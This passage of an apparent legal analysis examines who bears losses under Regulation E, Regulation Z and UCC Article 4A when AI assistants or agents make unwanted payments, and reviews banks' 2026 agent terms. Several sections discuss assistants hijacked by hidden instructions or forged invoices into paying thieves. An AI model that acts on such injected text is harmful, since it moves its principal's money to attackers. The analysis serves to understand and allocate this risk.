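But the bank owes provisional credit only if it takes more than 10 business days to investigate. It could reject the claim in the first week because Ana had given the assistant her password, and she would get nothing unless the bank or a court reversed that decision.

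## Whether a transfer by the owner's own agent counts as unauthorized

Ana's refund rights depend on whether the payment was an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". If it wasn't, the $50 limit doesn't apply, and her bank can reject the claim even if it believes everything she says.

### The definition

CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* contains the text of section 1005.2(m) of Regulation E and the official comments on it. A transfer from a consumer's account is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

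- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

Even then, an exclusion may apply. The transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer furnished the access device to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. The other exclusions cover fraud by the consumer or someone acting with her, and transfers by the bank or its employees. (A customer doesn't pay for a bank employee's error or theft either, because a separate comment says she has no liability for it.)

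The definition of an unauthorized transfer mentions only actual authority, which is permission the owner gave. It doesn't mention apparent authority, which is permission someone else could reasonably infer from the owner's behavior, even if she never gave it. If Ana asked her assistant to pay a roofer and it paid a stranger, the assistant had no actual authority for that payment, however normal the login looked to the bank.

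The condition that the customer received no benefit is easy to meet when the money went to a thief, but harder to meet after an unwanted purchase. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, January 2026) gives the example of an AI that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card. Lande, a lawyer who advises banks, points out that the customer would have to show she received no benefit. She would have trouble showing this if she had eaten the nuggets. An assistant that paid Ana's rent two weeks early would also have given her a benefit, even if she had told it to wait.

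A transfer that benefits the consumer falls outside the regulation's definition of an unauthorized transfer, so a benefit hurts the consumer's claim. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade association for US retail banks, reverses this by describing a benefit to the consumer as a reason the exclusion for furnished access devices would not apply.

### Giving someone the password

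The official comment on authority covers a consumer who gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, an access device and permission to make transfers. If that person exceeds the permission, the consumer is "fully liable" unless she has notified the bank. For example, if Ana lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $100 and he takes $900, she is liable for all $900.

The rule makes sense for relatives. Ana chose her brother, and the bank had no way to know about the $100 limit. The same reasoning applies to a limit she typed into her assistant's settings, because the bank never saw that either. The rule is harsher on Ana when the agent is software, since she has known her brother all her life and cannot inspect a language model. But the bank can't inspect the model either, and nobody asked the bank before connecting the assistant to her account.

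The comment describes a consumer who both furnishes the access device and grants authority to make transfers, which leaves a gap that could matter for some agents. Suppose Ana gave her password to a budgeting assistant only so that it could chart her grocery spending. She never authorized it to make transfers, so it could not have exceeded that authority. Her bank would reply that the exclusion in the regulation itself requires only that she furnished the device. The bank has the better argument from the text, but Ana's isn't hopeless, especially if the supplier had promised in writing that the product never moves money.

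Whether the customer furnished an access device also depends on what she handed over. A banking password is an access device, but a read-only token isn't, because nobody can start a transfer with it. Tokens that authorize payments are harder to classify because the bank issues them to the supplier's software, and the customer may have no way to use them herself.

The exclusion doesn't apply if someone obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. This protects a customer who gives her password to a fake assistant that criminals built to collect passwords. Lande raises a more ambitious argument, in which a customer says fraud led her to trust a genuine assistant that she thought would never buy 260 of anything. That argument would probably fail unless the supplier knew its claims were false, because a product can work badly without being a fraud.

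### Whether software can be the "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization, such as a corporation, partnership or government agency. An AI assistant is neither, so if one made a transfer, a court would have to decide whose transfer it was.

If the supplier runs the assistant on its own servers, it is the most natural choice, because it is an organization, Ana gave it her password, and its computers sent the payment order. The exclusion then applies to the supplier much as it would to her brother.

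A bank could also argue that the assistant is only a tool, like a web browser, and that Ana made the transfer herself. Contract law partly supports this. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions. But that rule is about forming contracts, and it gives little guidance on whether a customer authorized a particular debit.

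Treating the assistant as a tool would also have the odd result that Ana stayed responsible for its payments even after telling the bank it was out of control. Regulation E lets a customer end her responsibility for another person's transfers by telling the bank they are no longer authorized, but if the assistant's payments were all Ana's own, there would be no other person to name. That is a good reason to treat the supplier as that person.

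Some agents have no supplier in this position. An owner can run an open-source agent on her own computer and keep the password there. If the agent makes a transfer by mistake, it is hard to identify anyone other than the owner as the person who initiated the transfer.

Arguing that software isn't a person wouldn't help an owner show that her agent's transfer was unauthorized. It would take the transfer outside the exclusion, which covers access devices furnished to "a person", but the main definition also requires that "a person other than the consumer" made the transfer. If no such person did, the transfer wasn't unauthorized.

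General agency law has a similar problem because, as the Consumer Bankers Association points out, its standard definition of agency describes one person who agrees to act for another, with duties such as loyalty and care. Participants at the association's 2025 symposium debated whether software could fit that definition. The answer would affect what a supplier owes its customers, but it may not decide the dispute with the bank, because the exclusion depends on who received the access device and doesn't mention agency.

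### How the rules apply to Ana

Variant 1 matches the CFPB's example of a thief who hacks a company that holds the consumer's login. The CFPB's reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of company. Ana furnished her password to the supplier, not the thief, so the exclusion doesn't cover the thief. The CFPB published this reading as guidance, not as a regulation, but it follows closely from the regulation's text.

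Variant 3, in which the assistant misread its task, fits the comment on exceeded authority. Ana gave it access and permission to make payments, and it made one she didn't want. She would bear the $2,400 loss unless the recipient returned the money or the supplier paid. Regulation E also lists an "incorrect" transfer as an error that a bank must correct, but that is unlikely to help her, because the bank sent the amount ordered to the account named in the order.

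Variant 2, with the hijacked assistant, is much harder. Ana's best argument is that the outsider initiated the payment. He chose the recipient and the amount, the assistant was only his tool, and she gave him nothing. In the CFPB's mobile-wallet example, the transfer is unauthorized even though it came from the consumer's own hacked phone, with card details she had supplied. Ana can argue that the outsider hacked her assistant in the same way, using text instead of malicious software.

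The bank's best argument is that the outsider merely tricked someone Ana had trusted. Suppose a caller posing as a tax collector had persuaded her brother to send $2,400 with the password she gave him. Her brother would have initiated that transfer, and the exclusion would apply. Ana would also be unprotected if the caller had persuaded her to make the payment herself, because no one else would have initiated it. The bank can argue that a transfer by an assistant fooled by an email should be treated the same way.

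Whether the transfer counts as unauthorized should depend partly on how the assistant was hijacked. If its job was to pay invoices and it believed a forged one, the bank's comparison is better, because the assistant did the kind of thing Ana had asked for and was wrong about a fact. If a hidden instruction made it abandon a shopping task and empty her account, the case looks much more like the hacked phone. Many cases will fall between these two. The bank has the simpler argument, because it can easily prove that Ana gave the assistant her password, but it also has the burden of proof if nobody can establish what the assistant read.

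The table shows what Ana could lose if nobody recovers any money from the recipient. It assumes that she reported promptly and told the bank that the assistant no longer had permission to pay anyone.

| Case | The $2,400 | The $600 after her report | Most Ana can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1: a thief used her password | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | $50 |
| Variant 2, if the outsider initiated the payments | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | $50 |
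| Variant 2, if the supplier initiated them through the assistant | Excluded, because she furnished the password | Unauthorized | $2,400 |
| Variant 3: the assistant made a mistake | Excluded, because she furnished the password | Unauthorized | $2,400 |

### Telling the bank that the agent has no permission

Ana gets the $600 back in every row because the exclusion stops applying once she notifies the bank. After that, a payment by the assistant is a transfer by someone else, without actual authority and with no benefit to her. Her call doesn't change the status of the $2,400, which left her account before she called.

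The exclusion ends when the customer has told the bank that "transfers by that person are no longer authorized". If Ana says only that she doesn't recognize a payment, the bank might argue that she never withdrew the assistant's permission. It would be safer for her to name the assistant and its supplier, say that neither may make any more payments from her account, and follow up in writing.

The regulation requires notice to the financial institution, so pausing the assistant or telling the supplier isn't enough. An owner who spends a day dealing with the supplier before she calls the bank could be liable for any transfers the assistant makes that day.

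Banks may want time to act on the notice. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective May 21, lets a customer appoint delegates to use her accounts. It treats their transactions as authorized until she has told the bank to remove them and the bank has had a "reasonable opportunity" to do so. A bank with a similar term might argue that one hour was too short to stop Ana's assistant. But the exclusion in Regulation E has no grace period, and Wells Fargo's term makes an exception where the law provides otherwise. Under the regulation's wording, the bank should bear the $600 even if its staff worked quickly.

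This gives a bank a strong reason to replace the password during the call. If it leaves the old one working, it risks having to refund every later payment the assistant makes. If Ana gives the assistant the new password, she has once more furnished an access device, and the exclusion applies again.

A cautious owner might want to tell the bank before anything goes wrong, for example, that her assistant may look at the account but never pay anyone. It is unclear whether that would work. The words "no longer authorized" suggest that the person once had permission to make transfers, and a bank could also refuse to keep track of limits it cannot enforce.

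### Credit cards

Federal law treats credit cards differently. Under Regulation Z, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, or the amount charged before she notified the card issuer, whichever is less. Use is authorized if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so a cardholder can be liable for charges she only seemed to permit.

This makes no difference in variant 1, because the thief had no authority. If Ana asks her own assistant only to price a $1,200 laptop and it buys one, the issuer can argue that she gave it apparent authority by storing her card with it. The lawyers writing on Mondaq think the test arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the matter "at best, unclear", and raises the same question about an agent that an outsider has compromised.

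A cardholder can also lose a claim of unauthorized use because she benefited from sharing her account. The association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his card account. Because of that benefit, he could not claim unauthorized use, even though a different person may have made the charges. An owner who saves time by using an assistant hasn't been paid for access in the same way, but an issuer might make the comparison if a supplier gave her cash or credits for connecting a card.

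One clear advantage of credit cards is that an agent's owner can dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, without first proving that the agent lacked authority. The card networks' promises to cover unauthorized charges in full are less useful to her because they don't settle whether a purchase by her own agent was unauthorized.

She also hasn't yet paid a disputed credit card charge, while the money from a bank transfer has already left her checking account. A credit card is therefore safer than a debit card or a banking password for an assistant that only shops.

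### The banks' new terms

In October and November 2026, several large banks told customers that they would be held responsible for what their agents did. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on an earnings call, "There's a liability transfer." The reports disagree on some details, and several banks' exact wording is less clear than the headlines suggest.

Citi (2026) has the clearest text, a section on third-party AI agents that it added to its online user agreement in November. The section warns customers against using such agents. If a customer gives an agent her login or otherwise lets it into her account, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorized by her. She is responsible for its misunderstandings and unintended actions, and for anything it does beyond its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi also says it has no obligation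 to investigate whether the agent followed her instructions. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Citi goes further than the law on exceeded authority. If the login she gave the agent is later "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will treat anything anyone does with it as authorized by her. As written, this covers the thief in variant 1.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of terms effective November 24, says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". National Law Review describes the agreement's new section more strongly, as deeming every transaction the agent starts to be authorized by the customer.

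Sources give different effective dates for JPMorgan's new agreement. Durva More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that it took effect on October 27 and bars outside services from using customers' login details. National Law Review gives the date as January 1, 2027, and says that a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does. The bank may have set different dates for different customers, but neither source says so.

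Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America was limiting agents' access while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorized. The bank wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* instead says that the bank had already changed its terms to put the loss on customers. Bank of America is unlikely to have settled liability in its contract while still deciding how to assign it, so TechRadar may be describing a warning as a contract term.

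TechRadar also says that PNC and Citizens copied Citi's changes. Under30CEO's *AI Financial Assistant Risks Shift to You as Banks Rewrite Terms* (2026) reports the same about PNC but says that Citizens only emailed customers a warning, which doesn't necessarily change a contract.

| Bank | What it tells customers | Date | Does it block outside agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Giving an agent access authorizes everything it does | October 27, 2026, or January 1, 2027 | Yes |
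| Bank of America | A person should approve payments; reports differ on whether it changed its terms | October 2026 | It limits their access |
| Citi | The customer is responsible for the agent, and for anyone who obtains the login from it | November 2026 | Yes, according to its October statement; its agreement warns against agents and reserves the right to block them |
| Wells Fargo | The bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's | November 24, 2026 | Not outright, but it reserves the right to block some tools |
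| PNC | Terms similar to Citi's, according to press reports | November 18, 2026 | Unclear |
| Citizens | A warning by email or new terms, depending on the report | Week of November 16, 2026 | Unclear |

National Law Review is inconsistent about how many institutions block agents. It reports that four chose a "hard block" while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms, but it lists only three that block agents: JPMorgan, Citi and the brokerage Charles Schwab.

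Some banks forbid AI agents but still hold customers responsible for them. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* for its websites treat the use of AI agents designed to get around the bank's restrictions as unauthorized entry into its systems. A customer can authorize an agent to spend her money even if the bank bars that agent from its systems. Still, she could fairly ask why a bank that refuses to deal with her agent should be able to rely on the agent's instructions.

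Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Ally Bank emailed its customers a similar warning in November, and that the retailer Target now treats purchases made through AI agents as authorized by the customer.

### Why a contract can't remove the protection

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a right the Act gives a consumer. The CFPB says that a consumer may have given a third party actual authority, but that a contract can't restrict her rights beyond what the law provides. How the new terms affect a consumer's bank account therefore depends on whether they repeat existing law or try to change it.

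In variant 3, Citi's terms mostly repeat the comment on exceeded authority, which already makes Ana liable for her assistant's mistake, so the contract adds little to her liability. If a court decided that the transfer in variant 2 was unauthorized, the contract couldn't reverse that decision.

The clause on leaked logins should fail for a theft like variant 1, because a thief who hacks the supplier has no authority from Ana and the regulation protects her against him. Citi might argue that she agreed in advance to authorize anyone who got hold of her password, but if that were enough, every bank could add such a clause and the $50 limit would no longer protect customers. The clause might still have some effect when a supplier deliberately passes the login to a partner company that does part of the job, since Ana may have agreed to that when she signed up.

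Several other terms conflict with the Act or the regulation if a bank applies them literally to a consumer:

- **No duty to investigate.** A bank must investigate when a customer reports an unauthorized transfer in time. It may conclude that her agent made the payment and that she is liable, but it can't skip the investigation.
- **No exception for notice.** Citi's section on agents doesn't say that her responsibility ends when she tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. Regulation E says it does.
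- **Conclusive records.** Elsewhere in the agreement, Citi says its records of online activity are conclusive unless there is substantial evidence against them. In a dispute over an unauthorized transfer, the bank has to prove authorization, and a record of a correct password may not be enough.

Citi's exception for "applicable law" could keep some of these terms enforceable, but it appears in the sentence about an agent's errors and actions beyond its authority, not the one about leaked logins. Under the agreement, if one provision is invalid, the rest also remain in force. A court could therefore strike out the clause on leaks and still hold a customer responsible for her agent's mistakes.

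An unenforceable term can still cost customers money if they believe it. Someone whose password leaked from an assistant might read the agreement, conclude that she has no claim and never call the bank. She should still report the payment. Breaking a bank's rule against sharing passwords doesn't increase her share of an unauthorized loss.

The Act's ban on waivers protects only consumers. Citi's agreement also covers sole proprietors and other small businesses, which can't rely on the ban to escape the agreement's terms.

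### Where banks, suppliers and regulators stand

Banks' lawyers disagree on how settled the law is. An article on Mondaq calls the dispute between customer and bank "largely settled", because a customer who hands over her credentials is responsible for what follows unless she has notified the bank or the bank broke its own security procedures. That describes variant 3 well but is too broad for cases where a thief steals the credentials afterwards. Lande, by contrast, warns banks that they may end up paying for agents' mistakes. Neither source cites a court ruling on a transfer by an AI agent.

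In January, the Consumer Bankers Association also took a less definite position than its industry had written into contracts by November. It said the usual limit on consumers' losses "may not apply" to agents, and left open whether giving an agent access counts as furnishing an access device. It thought new legislation was unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and preferred rules that banks, merchants and AI developers would write for themselves.

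The banks also have a commercial reason to discourage agents, which could move customers' idle money to accounts that pay more interest. Apollo's chief economist estimated that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, according to Albu. This is a reason to read the banks' warnings about fraud with some care, though it doesn't make them wrong about the risk.

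Agent suppliers have responded mainly by changing their products. Google and Anthropic have introduced tools that can read financial information but not spend money. Meta, whose Muse assistant prompted much of the banks' concern, says it is developing a way for an agent to identify itself to the companies it deals with. Identification would help a bank tell Ana's assistant from Ana, but it wouldn't determine who pays for the assistant's mistake.

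A supplier may also have duties under Regulation E. The regulation treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers to a consumer. Ana's supplier used a password for her existing bank account, so it probably doesn't qualify. A supplier that gave her its own payment wallet might, and it would then have to investigate errors she reported. Otherwise she would have to rely on the supplier's contract or on ordinary claims such as negligence. Participants at the association's symposium doubted that many people would bring such small claims, given the cost and the fact that suppliers' terms often require arbitration and bar class actions.

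Representatives of the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the symposium, but its paper can't be taken as either group's view because the organizers didn't attribute comments to anyone. The main point in consumers' favor, from *Black Enterprise*, is that a bank's warning doesn't automatically override federal law.

Regulators have said little in public. The Consumer Bankers Association found in January that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents that make consumer payments. In October, bank executives raised the subject with the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment. According to Albu, officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but thought the law on authorization and liability might need clarifying. The CFPB is separately rewriting its open-banking rule and has not settled who counts as a consumer's authorized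 representative. Its decision could affect which agents banks must deal with, but not necessarily who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

Courts may take a long time to settle the question. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (March 2026) sends most disputes to arbitration, as does Wells Fargo's agreement from May. An arbitrator could decide that a hijacked assistant's payment was unauthorized and order a refund, but the decision wouldn't bind another bank facing the same claim.

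## Who bears the loss when a company's agent pays the wrong party

The company whose agent wired $180,000 to a thief may get back the $110,000 frozen at the recipient's bank, but the other $70,000 is missing. Because Regulation E doesn't protect businesses, the company's rights against its own bank come from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code.

Article 4A's drafters wrote it in 1989 with large transfers between businesses in mind. These transfers then exceeded $1 trillion a day, and no comprehensive law governed them. The article also covers companies' ACH credits and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025), certain instant payments. It therefore covers most of the ways an invoice-paying agent could send money.

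### Five questions about the order

The bank generally bears the risk of a fraudulent payment order, as Wollman (2014), in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, explained for a federal appeals court. It can shift the loss to the customer by showing that the customer authorized the order or that the bank checked it properly. Sections 4A-202 to 4A-204 come down to five questions:

1. **Did the company authorize the order?** If it did, or if agency law binds it anyway, the company pays.
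2. **Had the company and the bank agreed on a security procedure?** If not, the bank must refund an unauthorized order.
3. **Was the procedure commercially reasonable?** If not, the bank must refund.
4. **Did the bank follow the procedure in good faith, along with any limits the company had set?** The bank has to prove that it did.
5. **Can the company prove that the fraud didn't come through its own people or systems?** If it can, the loss goes back to the bank.

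Agency law can bind a company to a payment order it never approved, either through apparent authority or because the company knew of an impostor and failed to warn the bank. The drafters expected such arguments to decide few cases, because a bank usually sees only a message on a screen and can't tell who sent it, as they explain in official comments reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995). According to *Online Banking Security Procedures for Commercial Customers*, a bank that relies on agency law would have to show some pre-existing relationship, which is hard when the sender is an unknown thief. That relationship is easy to show with an AI agent, because the company set the agent up to send payment orders.

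The company's claim for the $70,000 probably fails here. If a bookkeeper had believed the forged email and sent the payment order, the order would have been authorized, because paying invoices was her job. The agent had the same job and made the same mistake, so its order was probably authorized too. If a court agrees, the company bears the loss regardless of how good the bank's security was. The remaining questions matter if the agent acted outside its job, for example by paying a new vendor when the company had limited it to existing ones, or if an outsider took control of it.

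The bank and its customer must have agreed to the security procedure, which might combine a password with a code from a token or require the bank to phone someone at the company. Checks that the bank runs on its own initiative don't count. The agreement doesn't have to be explicit. In the Choice Escrow case, the court counted software that recognized customers' computers as a security procedure, because customers had to register for the software to use the bank's online service.

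Under amendments drafted in 2022, whose text the North Carolina General Assembly has published, requiring an order to come from a known email address, internet address or phone number isn't a security procedure by itself. Where states have adopted that wording, a bank couldn't shift the loss just by showing that an order came from the agent supplier's usual servers.

Another amendment helps banks by requiring them to prove only that they met their own obligations under the procedure. If the procedure calls for two people to approve each wire and the company gives its agent both logins, the bank has still met its obligations. The amendment took effect in New York on June 3, 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025).

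A judge decides whether a bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable by considering what the customer asked for, the size and frequency of its usual payments, what else the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure has to suit the customer but doesn't have to be the best available. If a customer turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to bear the risk of a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable.

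The bank must also act in good faith and obey any restrictions the company has placed on its payments, unless a restriction conflicts with their agreement or arrives too late for the bank to act on it. One example in the official comments is a list of approved recipients. Such a list is probably the most useful protection for a company whose agent pays invoices. If the list includes account numbers and the agent can't edit it, a forged email that misleads the agent can't change which accounts the bank may pay.

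A bank can agree to take more of the loss than Article 4A requires, but its contract can't remove the protections these sections give the customer. It is therefore unclear how terms like Citi's, under which the customer authorizes everything her agent does, would affect companies. A court could treat such a term as evidence that the company gave its agent authority, or as an attempt to avoid the requirement for reasonable security.

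### How courts have applied the rules to stolen logins

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for home buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010. A virus on an employee's computer gave a thief her password and let him imitate the computer. He ordered one wire transfer abroad, and the bank carried it out.

The bank had offered Choice "dual control", in which a second employee approves each wire from a separate login. Choice declined and signed a waiver. Four months before the theft, a Choice director asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. The bank said it couldn't, and recommended dual control again. He replied that dual control would be hard "unless we all shared pass words," because one employee was often alone in the office.

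The court put the loss on Choice. It rejected the company's argument that a reasonable procedure must have a person review every order for irregularities. It also let the bank pursue its claim for attorney's fees. Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, reported that legal experts expected the ruling to discourage other victims from suing.

The bank did worse in a case involving Patco, a small construction company in Maine. *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (Lynch, 2012) describes six fraudulent withdrawals over seven days in May 2009, totaling $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, which left Patco $345,444 short.

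Patco used online banking mainly for its Friday payroll, and its largest payroll payment had been under $37,000. The thieves used an unfamiliar computer to pay strangers much larger sums. The bank's software gave the first withdrawal a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, while Patco's scores usually ranged from 10 to 214. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores or called Patco.

The bank had also set its software to ask security questions for every payment over $1, and the thieves had the answers. The appeals court found the procedure unreasonable because the bank asked the questions on nearly every payment and lacked other common safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *First Circuit Finds Bank's Online Security Procedures Commercially Unreasonable*. The bank lost even though its technology fully complied with federal examiners' guidance, according to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security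 Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012). The court did not decide what Patco's own responsibilities were, and the bank later agreed to repay Patco's loss.

In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica*, a federal court in Michigan ruled in 2011 that the bank had to bear its customer's loss because it couldn't prove it had acted in good faith. An Experi-Metal employee had typed his login details into a fake bank page, and thieves sent 93 wires worth about $1.9 million in under seven hours. About $560,000 was never recovered. The judge had already found the bank's security procedure reasonable, but good faith also required Comerica to deal fairly with a customer that rarely sent wires.

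Outside thieves sent the orders in all three cases, so the rulings don't settle what happens when a company's own software sends the order. But they suggest which safeguards would help. Security questions add little protection if the agent stores the answers, and the same is true of dual control if the agent has both logins. A bank that ignores its own warnings while an agent sends 93 wires could lose for the same reasons as Comerica or Ocean Bank (Patco's bank), but only if the company can first show that it didn't authorize the wires.

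Suing over a sum like $70,000 is also risky. In 2012, a bank settled with a California escrow firm by covering its loss of nearly $400,000 and its attorney's fees, but Krebs on Security described the outcome as notable because such cases usually ended in the bank's favor. Legal costs don't fall in proportion to the amount in dispute, and a company may also have to pay the bank's legal fees if its contract requires it.

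### How long the company has to object

If the bank isn't entitled to keep the payment, it must refund it with interest. The company should report an unauthorized order within a reasonable time, and no later than 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment or debit. If the company reports late, it loses only the interest. At an illustrative 5% a year, 90 days' interest on $70,000 is about $860.

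The later deadline matters much more, because a customer that doesn't object within a year of receiving notice of the payment loses its right to the money under the New York State Senate's *Preclusion of Objection to Debit of Customer's Account* (2014). According to the Commercial Division Blog, New York's highest court has held that a bank can't shorten that year by contract, but has allowed a 14-day limit for objecting to checks.

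A different rule covers mistakes the company makes in its own orders, such as an extra zero. The company normally has to pay the bank and recover the excess from the recipient. But the bank bears the loss if it and the company had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the company followed the procedure, and the bank missed the error by not following it. The company must then report the error within 90 days or compensate the bank for any loss the delay causes.

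An agreed check on payments could help a company whose agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the company and its bank had agreed that the bank would confirm any payment to an unfamiliar account number. If the agent picked the wrong vendor from a list and the bank skipped the check, the bank would have to bear the loss. The company might make the same argument if a forged email led the agent to pay a thief, since the company meant to pay a vendor. The bank would reply that the agent intended to pay exactly the account it named.

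### When the loss goes back to the bank

Even if a bank followed a reasonable procedure in good faith, a company can still avoid the loss from an unauthorized order. It must prove that neither of two kinds of people caused the order, directly or indirectly. The New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* contains the rule:

- **People the company trusted with payments.** This covers anyone who has ever had duties to act for the company on payment orders or the security procedure.
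- **People who got in through the company.** This covers anyone who gained access to the equipment or systems the company uses to send orders. It also covers anyone who obtained information that helped breach the procedure from a source the company controls, without the bank's permission.

The rule covers a dishonest bookkeeper, a bookkeeper who left years ago and kept the codes, and an employee who sells a password to a thief. It applies even if the company did nothing wrong. The exception would not have helped Choice Escrow, because the thief got the password from its own employee's computer.

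According to the official comments, a thief needs inside knowledge to defeat a good security procedure, and that knowledge must come from either the customer or the bank. If the company can prove that its side wasn't the source, the knowledge probably came from the bank's side. The exception is therefore most useful to the company when a bank employee leaked the codes or thieves broke into the bank's systems.

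A theft from the agent supplier is harder to classify. In the comments, the excluded sources include "an agent or former agent of the customer", and a supplier that holds the company's login and sends its payments fits that description well, though the company could argue that it doesn't control the supplier's servers. The company would have a better argument if the bank had provided the agent, because the information would then have come from the bank's side.

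Proof is another obstacle. The drafters assumed that a criminal investigation and a thorough internal one would follow every large fraud, and that the company could use the findings. An investigation of a $180,000 wire may be much less thorough. The company would need complete logs from its own systems and the supplier's to show that nobody got in through either, and any gap would count against it because it has the burden of proof.

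### Is the agent an employee, a tool or an outsider?

If the agent is treated like a dishonest employee, the company bears the loss, even though software has no motive to steal. Article 4A makes companies responsible for people they trusted with payments because companies choose and supervise those people. The company also chose its agent, decided which accounts the agent could use and could have limited what it paid. The company's bank could do none of this, except enforce a limit if the company asked.

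The exception refers to a "person", as Regulation E does, so the company might argue that software isn't one. That argument will probably fail, because the bank could name as that person the agent's supplier, or the employee who set up the agent and so at least indirectly caused what it did.

If the agent is only a tool, like accounting software, any wire it sends is the company's own order. Article 4A has a similar rule for outside systems that transmit orders to a bank. According to the South Carolina Senate's text, such a system acts as the sender's agent, and if it garbles an order, the sender is bound by the garbled version. A system that decides whom to pay does more than transmit orders, but a bank could argue that a company should bear even more responsibility for software it allowed to make that decision.

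If the agent had no payment duties, the company's best comparison is to an outsider. Suppose a research assistant finds a banking password in a shared folder and uses it to send a wire. The company didn't authorize that order, so the bank must rely on its security procedure. If the procedure was sound, the company still bears the loss, because the assistant got the password from the company's own files.

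As with Ana's hijacked assistant, the bank has the better argument if the company's agent paid a plausible forged invoice. If an attacker took over the agent with a hidden instruction, the attacker resembles the thief who imitated an employee's computer at Choice Escrow, and the company has a good argument that it never authorized the order. But the attacker used the company's own systems to send the order, so the company can't use the exception for outside fraud. It can recover from its bank only if the bank's security or conduct was inadequate.

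| How a court sees the agent | Did the company authorize the wire? | Who bears the missing $70,000? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee deceived by a forged invoice | Yes | The company |
| An employee who broke a limit the bank didn't know about | Probably, if the company gave the agent a login with full payment rights | The company; if there was no authority, the bank pays only if its security or good faith was lacking |
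| A tool | Yes | The company, unless the bank skipped an agreed check for errors |
| An outsider with a stolen login | No | The company, unless the bank's security or good faith was lacking |
| A tool under an outsider's control | Probably not | The company, unless the bank's security or good faith was lacking |

The choice of comparison matters mainly when the bank ignored its own warnings, because a company that authorized the wire can't hold that failure against the bank. If the bank did its job, the company bears the loss either way.

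### A vendor's name with a thief's account number

The company may have a better claim if the wire named a real vendor but gave the thief's account number. The recipient's bank can rely on the number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people. The company then doesn't have to pay for the wire if it proves that the account's owner wasn't entitled to the money. The company's bank can defeat this claim by proving that the company knew, before the bank accepted the order, that banks might rely on the number.

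A signed notice is enough, and banks commonly include one in their account agreements. The company should still check for one, because without proof of notice its bank would have to bear the $70,000 loss even though the company authorized the wire. The same rule applies whether an agent or a bookkeeper sent the wire.

A claim against the recipient's bank is hard to win. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a company received a forged email and sent about $559,000 meant for a steel vendor to a stranger's account. The credit union's software flagged mismatched names, but nobody reviewed the warnings. A federal appeals court still ruled for the credit union because it hadn't actually known about the mismatch. The ruling gives receiving banks little reason to read such warnings, so the company should have its agent or staff confirm any new account number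 with the vendor.

### The contract with the agent supplier

If the company can't recover from its bank, it may have a claim against the agent supplier. Article 4A doesn't determine who pays in that dispute. According to Mondaq, courts would have to apply general principles case by case, considering what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

The company's strongest claim would be that the agent's supplier broke a specific promise, such as a promise that the agent would pause whenever a vendor's bank details changed. A general promise that the software works as described is less useful, because the supplier can argue that the agent correctly read the email it received. The company could also claim negligence, though a contract may restrict that claim.

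A liability cap may make even a valid claim worth little. In 2025, OpenAI's services agreement for businesses limited each side's liability in most cases to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the company paid its supplier $1,000 a month under a similar term, it could recover at most $12,000, leaving $58,000 of the loss uncovered. The supplier might also argue that a misdirected wire is an indirect loss, which software contracts often exclude altogether.

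An indemnity may not cover this loss. In software contracts, it usually covers claims by third parties, such as a claim that the software infringes a copyright. The company has lost its own money, so it would need wording that covers payments the agent sends to the wrong recipient. A higher liability cap for such payments would be worth more than a broad indemnity with the ordinary cap.

Small companies may not be able to negotiate either. According to Mondaq, large merchants can shift the risk of disputed purchases to agent platforms by contract, while smaller ones have less leverage. Small companies that use agents to pay bills probably have the same problem. They can still set a low payment limit and require a person to approve every new account number, which costs less than a lawsuit over the cap.

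### Crime and cyber insurance

Lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies to check how their cyber, crime and social-engineering cover would respond to a payment by an agent. The answer depends on the wording of the policy, and several kinds of cover can look relevant:

| Cover | What it usually pays for | Problem with the agent's wire |
|---|---|---|
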